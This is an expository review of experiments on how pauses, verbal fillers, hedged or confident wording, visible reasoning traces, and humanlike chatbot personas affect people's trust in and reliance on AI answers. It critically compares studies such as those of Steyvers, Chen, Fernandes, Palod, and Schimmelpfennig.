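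Park and colleagues took their idea from research on "slow technology", which treats waiting as an opportunity to reflect. On this view, the pause works by giving users time to think, whatever they believe the machine is doing. Park and colleagues had in mind decisions such as whether to consider someone for parole, where a few extra seconds do little harm. But people may not use the time this way. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five described using it productively, for example by planning their next question or rereading the instructions.

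### Expected difficulty and other explanations

Efendić and colleagues explain their results by how hard people think a task is. In the third study, 81% of participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants believed that a slow response meant more effort in both cases. Perceived effort was associated with higher perceived accuracy for the human colleague but not for the algorithm, presumably because people don't value effort on an easy task. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people might even see an algorithm's slowness as a sign of a bug.

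Two smaller studies, each with 100 people, tested this explanation by varying the difficulty of the predictions. A prediction was supposedly easy if nine or ten useful pieces of information were available and very difficult if only one or two were. For difficult predictions, people judged slow responses to be more accurate than quick ones. For easy predictions, they judged quick responses to be more accurate in one study, and speed made no difference in the other.

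Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though, because in both studies slowness still affected ratings of the colleague and the algorithm differently. It raised ratings of the colleague but had no statistically significant effect on ratings of the algorithm. People seem to hold some further belief about machines, or perhaps they just have less experience interpreting an algorithm's response time. The main result also doesn't hold for every description of an algorithm. In a supplementary study, people rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

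The same explanation could account for the gap between StatCast and GPT-4o. People expect a computer to predict sales instantly because the task looks like calculation, but a nine-second pause may seem about right for advising a friend about a change of career, which looks more like thinking. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues didn't ask participants how hard they thought the tasks were for the model.

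*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), a master's thesis, tested more directly whether expected difficulty matters. In a simulated text chat, 36 people saw prepared answers to simple and complex questions after either 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe each one. If expected difficulty matters, people should believe quick answers more often for simple questions and slow answers more often for complex ones. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Further analyses suggested that delay mattered more when people found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct.

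Participants believed 64.7% of the answers even though they knew that half were wrong, and this had little to do with timing.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Tan and colleagues found higher ratings of thoughtfulness, while Efendić and colleagues found lower ratings of accuracy. Both results could hold for the same system, because a reply can seem considerate and detailed without seeming more likely to be true. The flat trust ratings fit this reading, since participants rated their trust in the information.

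Another difference is that most participants in the StatCast studies saw quick and slow predictions side by side, which makes speed hard to ignore, while Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one delay. This can't be the whole explanation, because Efendić and colleagues also ran a study in which each of 236 people saw only quick or only slow football predictions. The slow ones still scored lower, at 4.06 against 4.68 on a combined scale of accuracy and persuasiveness. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth. Repeated exposure to a slow algorithm made people think less of it, which is a reason for caution about any benefit of delay seen in a 25-minute session.

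Expectations may also have changed since 2020. People who have used a chatbot's slower "thinking" mode have some reason to associate waiting with better answers, which few people would have had with a sales-forecasting program. Repeating the StatCast studies with a chatbot, and making participants wait instead of describing a delay to them, would show how much of the conflict comes from the kind of system and how much from the use of described delays.

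### "Um" in synthetic speech

People often fill pauses with "um" or "uh", and designers of voice systems have copied the habit. Google's Duplex, introduced in 2018, phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Its engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias explained that it used "hmm" and "uh" to sound more natural and to signal that it was still processing.

Listeners often hear fillers as a sign of doubt. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams played recorded answers to general-knowledge questions to listeners and asked them to rate how well the speaker knew the answer. They gave lower ratings to answers that followed a filler than to answers that followed a silent pause.

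In *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), Kirkland and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the fillers, pitch and speaking rate of a synthetic voice that imitated spontaneous talk. The voice sounded most confident when it was low-pitched, fast and free of fillers, and least confident when it was high-pitched and slow with a filler in the middle of the sentence. Fillers had the strongest influence. Listeners rated how confident the speaker sounded, not how much they trusted it, but a confidence rating is closer to a judgment about the answer than a friendliness rating would be.

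A pause in a text chat and an "um" in speech may therefore have opposite effects, even though both imitate a person thinking. Some readers take the pause as a sign of care, while listeners tend to take the "um" as a sign of uncertainty. Adding fillers to make a voice friendlier may also make its correct answers less convincing. Whether that does harm depends on how much people already trusted the voice.

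Voice may also change how people interpret silence. Lavnikevich repeated the text experiment with 34 people who read questions aloud and heard the answers in a synthetic voice. Participants tended to believe answers more often after the short delay, for both simple and complex questions, and the weak pattern from the text version did not recur. Six seconds is a long silence in conversation, where a person would normally have said something by then. Both experiments were small, so the difference between them is only suggestive. In the voice version, participants believed 68.2% of the answers, again knowing that half were wrong.

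### Hedges and confident phrasing

Readers need to infer less from a written hedge than from a pause, because the hedge states the doubt openly. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants reported less confidence in the engine and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

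Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This may be because "it's not clear" can mean that doctors disagree, which is no reason to doubt the engine's account of what they think, whereas "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the engine's own answer. The first-person phrase did more to reduce overreliance, even though critics of humanlike design often object to machines that call themselves "I".

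The same caution could have done harm if the search engine had almost always been right. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a tone unrelated to the quality of the reasoning it accompanied.

Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They separately randomized whether the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

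| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect on error reporting.

The percentages in the first column appear to include sound reasoning as well as flawed. Participants reported an error in 39% of the cases with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. These average about 58%, which is higher than any figure in the table. Participants also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases where there was none. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms along with correct detections. If so, part of the effect is that participants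 became less likely to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which were already the hardest error to notice.

Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported no error trusted the system more. Their average trust rating was 3.12, compared with 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.23 for sound reasoning. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who already agreed with a verdict may have read the reasoning less closely. Moral verdicts also have no agreed correct answers, and tone might have a different effect when people can look up the answer, as with a question about drug interactions.

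### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Language models have information about how likely their answers are to be right, and a hedge could convey it. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter it chooses can serve as a measure of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with how confident people were in the model's answers when they saw only its words.

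Across two experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, each answer came with the model's default explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones. The researchers had also chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

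Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination. For calibration, they grouped answers by the confidence people had expressed and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If people were 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those answers were right, the gap was 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. It was much larger for the people than for the models, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were too confident.

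The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the default explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so they missed most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

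In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People had less confidence in answers that expressed more doubt, but more confidence in answers with longer explanations. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Readers who judged by ease of processing should have preferred the shorter versions, so this result fits the effort heuristic better, although the study didn't vary how readable the explanations were.

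Discrimination was so close to chance partly because the hedges were uninformative. Each question appeared with all three levels of doubt, shown to different people, regardless of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the level of doubt matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations, for all three models. The same phrases became useful once they depended on the model's confidence.

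This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers tuned the cutoffs between the three levels of doubt to their data, though they report that the exact values made little difference. Repeated use of a consistent system might strengthen the effect, because users could learn what "somewhat sure" means in practice, or weaken it if they stopped noticing the phrase.

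Telling a model to sound unsure can damage its answer as well as the reader's judgment of it. On a question about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it gave the reason that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader without much physics could have taken this for a serious objection.

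The same principle applies to pauses and fillers. A voice assistant could say "um" only before answers that the model assigns a low probability, and listeners would probably understand it as doubt. A silent pause would work less well because some people would take it as a sign of extra care. Steyvers and colleagues obtained their results with words whose meaning readers already knew.

Better judgment of the AI did not lead to better decisions in this study. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the answer the model had explained. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, because recognizing a doubtful answer did not help them identify the correct one. A well-placed "I'm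 not sure" could help a patient with a question about ibuprofen more than it helped these participants, because the patient can ask a pharmacist.

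## Experiments on visible reasoning

Unlike a silent pause, a reasoning panel gives the user text to check during the wait. A user who reads it closely might find a mistaken step and reject the answer, while one who skims it might accept the answer because the text looks thorough. Researchers have studied which happens more often, and their results depend partly on what they put in the panel.

### What users see

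DeepSeek lets users read the full, raw reasoning trace of its open-weight model R1. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary is much shorter and can leave out the model's repetitions and false starts.

Other panels contain a statement of intent, a sentence or two about what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) give the example "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental" and write that commercial chatbots increasingly display such sentences. Such a statement contains no steps toward the answer, so a user can't find a faulty step in it.

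Users may also confuse a trace with a justification that the model writes after answering. On screen, the justification can look just like a summary of the model's reasoning.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with a different kind of text. Participants saw five questions with the model's answers and the accompanying text. They rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as the least interpretable and the most demanding to read. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations of those traces were rated better, and correct step-by-step solutions generated by an algorithm were rated best.

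Whether any of this text reflects what the model computed is a separate question. The experiments below concern its effect on people.

### Advice that leaves out what the user knows

In the largest of these experiments, participants should sometimes have overruled the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, whose qualities were rated from 1 to 5. A formula the researchers invented determined the right answers, giving the most weight to personality fit, less to experience and the least to education.

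For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They never learned which decisions were correct.

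One group saw a spinner labeled "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the same recommendation. A typical reason was that the company had once turned down someone with a better education and the same experience. A language model had condensed both texts from Gemini's much longer reasoning, so even the three-paragraph "extensive" version was closer to a summary than a full trace.

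| | Spinner only | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen, Gao and Liang use "trust" to mean agreement with the AI, which is a measure of reliance. Participants in every group agreed with the AI less often once they had the extra rating, as they should have. But agreement was still about four points higher among those who saw reasoning than among those who saw the spinner, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important fact.

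The drop in the last row, from 18.2 points to 15.0, probably overstates the harm. Each figure is a group's accuracy with the extra rating minus its accuracy without it. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants had no private information, because the AI's judgment was then better than theirs and agreeing with it helped. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started from a higher level and had less to gain. With the extra rating, their accuracy must have been less than 3.2 points below that of the groups that saw no reasoning.

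The extra agreement probably came from the text itself, or perhaps from the animation that displayed it word by word. All three groups knew that the AI was "thinking", so that belief can't explain the difference. The wait can't explain it either, at least for the one-paragraph group, because the researchers matched the spinner's duration to the time that paragraph took to appear. Three paragraphs produced hardly more agreement than one, although in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations had raised people's confidence.

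Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not protect participants from this effect. But the task was artificial, and few people have strong convictions about candidates described only by three numbers. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that real experts might resist the AI more because they are confident in their own knowledge, or less if its reasoning used the authoritative jargon of their field.

### Summaries, full traces and test scores

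In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared summaries with full traces. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic questions like those on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each question appeared beside a chatbot, which participants had to consult at least once. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a short summary of its reasoning followed by the answer, and a third watched the full trace appear and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered only five of the ten correctly.

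| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust without improving performance. The comparison is fairly well controlled because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. However, only participants who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness and their confidence in the model's answer after every question, which may have influenced their answers to the final trust questionnaire.

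Full traces raised trust about as much and lowered scores by about 0.7 questions out of ten. But for this group the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, because the company provides only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. The two models scored the same on these questions, but one may have written more persuasively or made mistakes that were harder to spot.

The button may also have affected scores, in either direction. Fernandes and colleagues expected it to help, since participants could form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, so they regard the drop in scores as a cautious estimate. But anyone who didn't press it had to work from the trace alone, which could have lowered scores. The experiment shows that people did worse with this particular combination of model, trace and button, but it can't show how much the length of the trace contributed.

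All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. The researchers had promised a bonus to anyone who estimated their score exactly, so participants had a reason to be realistic. Their confidence in each answer was also only a weak guide to whether it was right. On the discrimination measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, the three groups scored only 0.56 to 0.59, and neither kind of reasoning reliably changed the scores.

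Participants found the chatbot more interesting and exciting when it showed reasoning. In a statistical analysis that included both enjoyment and trust, only enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores. Fernandes and colleagues think this is because readers mistake the ease of reading smooth text for understanding. Their explanation fits summaries better than full traces, because other people found raw traces hard to read and about 10% of the full-trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing. Some asked the chatbot to shorten them. Participants still enjoyed full traces as much as summaries.

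Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. Only a minority in either group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning (21% in the full-trace group and 29% in the summary group). In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the AI and 31% let it guide them through the problem. In the summary group, 27.5% mostly took the AI's answers.

### Statements of intent

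Cox and colleagues tested panels that contained no reasoning about the user's problem. Each of their 234 participants told a GPT-4o chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had brought up difficult feelings. The chatbot gave one or two sentences of advice on each topic. It used the same prompt to generate advice in every group, so the advice was comparable across groups, though not identical.

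One group of 77 people first saw a "thinking" panel with a statement about emotional support, such as the aim of providing "a safe and supportive environment". Another 80 people first saw a panel with a statement about expertise, and the remaining 77 saw no panel.

On a combined scale of "understanding and trust" from 0 to 100, the chatbot averaged 71.6 with expert thinking, 65.4 with emotional thinking and 61.7 with none. Only the difference between expert thinking and none was statistically significant. Only one of the scale's four questions is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so a higher score could mean only that people felt better understood.

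Participants rated the chatbot as warmer when it displayed emotional thinking than when it displayed no thinking (4.71 against 4.01 out of 7), and as more emotionally responsive (49.1 against 35.2 out of 100). Ratings of competence did not differ significantly among the groups, even though one of the thinking panels was entirely about expertise.

The panel stayed on screen for five seconds before the advice appeared, but the control group had no panel and no matching wait. The higher trust score for expert thinking may therefore come from the words, the pause or both. Some participants mentioned the pause, and one wrote that when the chatbot "paused to think, it made the conversation feel more real and human". The two thinking groups had the same wait, so comparing them isolates the effect of the words. Emotional wording raised emotional responsiveness by about ten points over expert wording,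 but the two groups did not differ reliably in understanding or trust.

The expert panel also promised evidence-based advice, but the system did nothing to ensure that the advice was based on evidence. In one example, the chatbot stated that it would rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". GPT-4o wrote that statement and the advice in response to separate prompts. The prompt for the advice did not ask for evidence and was the same one used for the control group. A participant nevertheless wrote that the panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". By Liao and Sundar's definition, such a panel is not a warranted cue, because the advice was no better researched than the advice given without a panel.

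The display backfired for some people, who expected a detailed, personal reply and got two sentences of ordinary advice. One of them wrote, "The effort displayed did not match the outcome." Visitors to Buell and Norton's mock dating site had a similar reaction when a visible search ended in a poor match.

### Accepting wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether visible reasoning helps people notice wrong answers, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so most could follow the language of an explanation but could not solve such problems.

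Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw R1's full trace, and a third also saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a related model had written after R1 answered. One group's explanations argued only that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

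| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The table doesn't support what Palod and colleagues say about traces in their abstract. They call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and state that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, a simple measure of this ability, was as large with the trace as with two-sided arguments.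 The trace and two-sided groups each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group.

The abstract's description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by about 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

Another claim conflicts with the paper's own figures. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, false trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in all the others. They attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every group had similar backgrounds.

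None of these differences is well established, because the main text reports no significance tests and each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgments. A seven-point difference, like the one between 54% and 47% of wrong answers accepted, often arises by chance in groups of this size. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with a full trace is less likely to be chance, but four judgments by the same person are not independent. The experiment is too small to show whether traces or two-sided arguments work better.

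An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, better supports the general worry about explanations. Explanations from a language model led people to rely more on both its right and its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model's reply contained sources or visible inconsistencies.

Participants rated the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. The figure was 83% for the one-sided explanations, even though these were written by a different model that had no part in producing the answer. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't.

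This reaction had some basis. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. A confusing trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer. A summary may hide that sign by making a muddled trace look orderly, although this experiment can't establish this. Some participants may also have called a trace unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

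### Arguments on both sides

A one-sided explanation gives the reader no reason to look for a mistake. Palod and colleagues compare a two-sided explanation to academic peer review, where a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure, a chatbot could give its answer, its reasons, and then the strongest argument that the answer is wrong.

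Two-sided explanations can help only if the case against a wrong answer is usually more convincing than the case against a right one. A language model can write a fluent objection to anything. If its objections were all equally persuasive, users would accept fewer right and wrong answers alike, and would be no better at telling them apart. In the experiment, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer, which suggests that the arguments contained some information about the errors. Participants also found the two-sided explanations helpful 72% of the time, more often than traces or summaries.

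Two-sided arguments led people to reject more answers, both right and wrong, than a full trace did. This is worthwhile when a wrong answer is dangerous, as it can be with drug interactions, but not when the system is rarely wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and participants had rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 74% of their decisions would have been good with the trace and 67% with the two-sided arguments.

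Other attempts to reduce reliance on wrong answers have had a similar drawback. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words with the highest model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but in general none made people better at relying on the AI only when it was right. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

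Fernandes and colleagues propose that a chatbot should ask "What do you think?" while it prepares its answer, so that users have their own reasoning to compare with the AI's. Chen, Gao and Liang's results give reason to doubt this would work, because their participants decided before seeing any advice and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. But those participants only had to choose whether to hire someone. Writing down reasons takes more thought and might make it easier to notice a conflict with the AI's reasons.

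### Users who can check the reasoning

Traces might still help people who know enough to check them. Sun, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026) with easy factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each of the 68 participants saw six answers, each with a step-by-step rationale. The researchers planted a flaw in half of the rationales. They also varied whether the rationale ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of hesitation or neither. One group saw the rationale at once, another after a short delay, and a third only after clicking a button.

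Participants apparently noticed many of the flaws. They accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one, and rated the information as more trustworthy when the rationale was sound (4.09 against 3.81 out of 5). In the Miami example, however, the answer was correct with either rationale. The flawed one placed Miami in California but still concluded that the city is not on the West Coast. If the other questions followed this pattern, participants who rejected an answer because of its flawed rationale rejected a correct answer. Their lower trust in the system could still be reasonable, since a model that places Miami in California may well get the next question wrong.

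Confident wording increased acceptance whether or not the rationale was sound. In earlier experiments, it had similarly made people less likely to report errors. The timing of the rationale had no significant effect, but with about 23 people in each timing group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The experiment can't support Sun and colleagues' claim that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did, because every group had access to rationales.

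Many participants described checking the AI's logic. One valued separate steps because they showed where an answer was going wrong. The rationales were short and concerned familiar facts, so judging them took little effort. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment had harder questions, and most did not describe checking anything.

The format of the reasoning also affects how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem split into smaller ones. They planted an error in some of the texts and asked participants to find it.

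People preferred reasoning presented as a plan or as a problem split into parts, but plain steps helped them more in detecting and locating errors. With the formats they preferred, they reported more errors that weren't there, and they had high trust and little willingness to check. User preference is therefore a poor guide to which formats help people judge an answer. The reasoning in this study averaged about four steps, so the results don't show that a raw trace thousands of words long would work as well as plain steps did.

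Making reasoning easier to use may not affect trust. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people saw solutions to mathematical word problems, which many adults can check for themselves. They found reasoning rewritten with users in mind more useful and easier to use than the standard kind, but it made no significant difference to their trust, how accurately they judged the solutions, or how likely they were to correct them. The rewritten reasoning was considerably longer, which may have canceled out its advantages.

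In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 64% with a full trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem improved from 47% to 59% with a trace. These results are weak evidence against the idea that knowledgeable users benefit most, because both comparisons rest on few judgments and on people's own ratings of what they knew. Still, someone who already knows the answer doesn't need a trace, and a plausible one could lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

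Chen, Gao and Liang's participants more clearly had what they needed to check the AI, yet they still relied on it too much. They knew each candidate's personality fit and could see that the AI's reasoning never mentioned it. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people verify an explanation only when it is easy enough to do so. A trace might then be most useful when it contains something specific to look up, such as the name of the blood pressure tablet that, according to the chatbot, could interact with ibuprofen.

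Fernandes and colleagues suggest a more direct test of this. Participants would do a single kind of task, with some questions whose answers they could check in one click, for example with a calculator or search engine, and others they had no way to check. If traces help by making answers easier to check, they should improve participants' judgment only on the questions they can check.

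## Experiments on emotion, voice and persona in chatbots

Unlike a reasoning trace, a name, a warm tone or a human voice gives users nothing to check. If these displays raise trust, they must do so by changing how people see the system, perhaps by making it seem more like a person or more concerned about the user. Researchers have tested this by comparing more humanlike and more machinelike versions of the same chatbot.

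### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues, reports the largest of these studies, two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

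The 75% figure may be high largely because the questionnaire raised the subject of consciousness. When the researchers asked open questions about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two people who labeled a sample by hand often disagreed. Still, response speed clearly affects whether a chatbot seems human, though its effect on trust is a separate question.

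The second experiment had 2,400 participants from six countries and varied two sets of chatbot features. One set, which the researchers call design characteristics, gave the chatbot a human emoji and a name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other set, conversational sociability, added empathy, warmth, friendly follow-up questions and a style that adapted to the user's. A quarter of the participants got both sets, a quarter got neither, and the rest got one or the other.

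With both sets, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale. They did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent, or trust it more in either the questionnaire or the trust game played for money. The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations, so this is better evidence of no effect than most null results.

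Before the game, however, the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximize its own points. A friendly manner may have little effect after that warning, so the result might not apply to a chatbot that people expect to help them.

People wrote more to the humanlike version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps partly because that version also wrote more. The conversations had no right answers and nobody had to act on what the chatbot wrote, so the study did not measure reliance or calibration.

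### Differences between countries

The effects differed between countries, which the overall averages did not show. In Brazil, humanlike design increased self-reported trust and made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more inclined to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, all three measures fell in one condition, where the chatbot had the name, emojis and uneven timing but no added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users are more familiar with humanlike machines and may therefore expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic.

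This explanation is doubtful because even the version with both sets of features did not seem significantly more humanlike to Japanese participants. The same was true in Egypt and India, although according to the abstract, the design increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries". Japanese participants may instead have disliked the emojis or the uneven timing.

The country results could also be partly due to chance. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect moderate effects but not small ones. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be statistically significant. The researchers present the country results as exploratory. They had planned to register their analysis in advance,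 but an upload problem prevented this.

The researchers conclude that risk "is not inherent to humanlike design" and depends on how the design interacts with culture, so they oppose blanket restrictions. Their experiment is good evidence that humanlike design doesn't always raise trust, but much weaker evidence that such design is safe. A chat about food gives people little reason to depend on the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ for medical advice or a personal crisis. Even where the design didn't raise trust, trust may already have been too high. Critics of humanlike AI also worry about emotional attachment, so the longer messages and the Brazilian participants' greater readiness to see the chatbot as a friend are not obviously reassuring.

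### A voice and the word "I"

Because the conversations were open-ended, people who used different versions also read different answers. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Believing Anthropomorphism* by writing the answers in advance. They had 2,165 American adults send 20 preset questions to a simulated chatbot. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical, so both versions were equally accurate.

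People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The study did not record whether anyone checked or followed an answer.

The voice may have worked by making the system seem more like a person. It may also have made the answers easier to take in, since people could read and listen at the same time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

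The word "I" had no general effect on how accurate answers seemed, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers less so. Cohn and colleagues speculate that people took "I" as a sign of expertise in answers about medication and of mere opinion in answers about careers. One medication question was whether someone who takes Tylenol can also take Topamax. "I found" could make a wrong answer to such a question slightly more believable, but the study didn't test wrong answers.

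Cohn and colleagues recommend adding a voice only when the model's confidence is high, or making the voice sound uncertain when its confidence is low.

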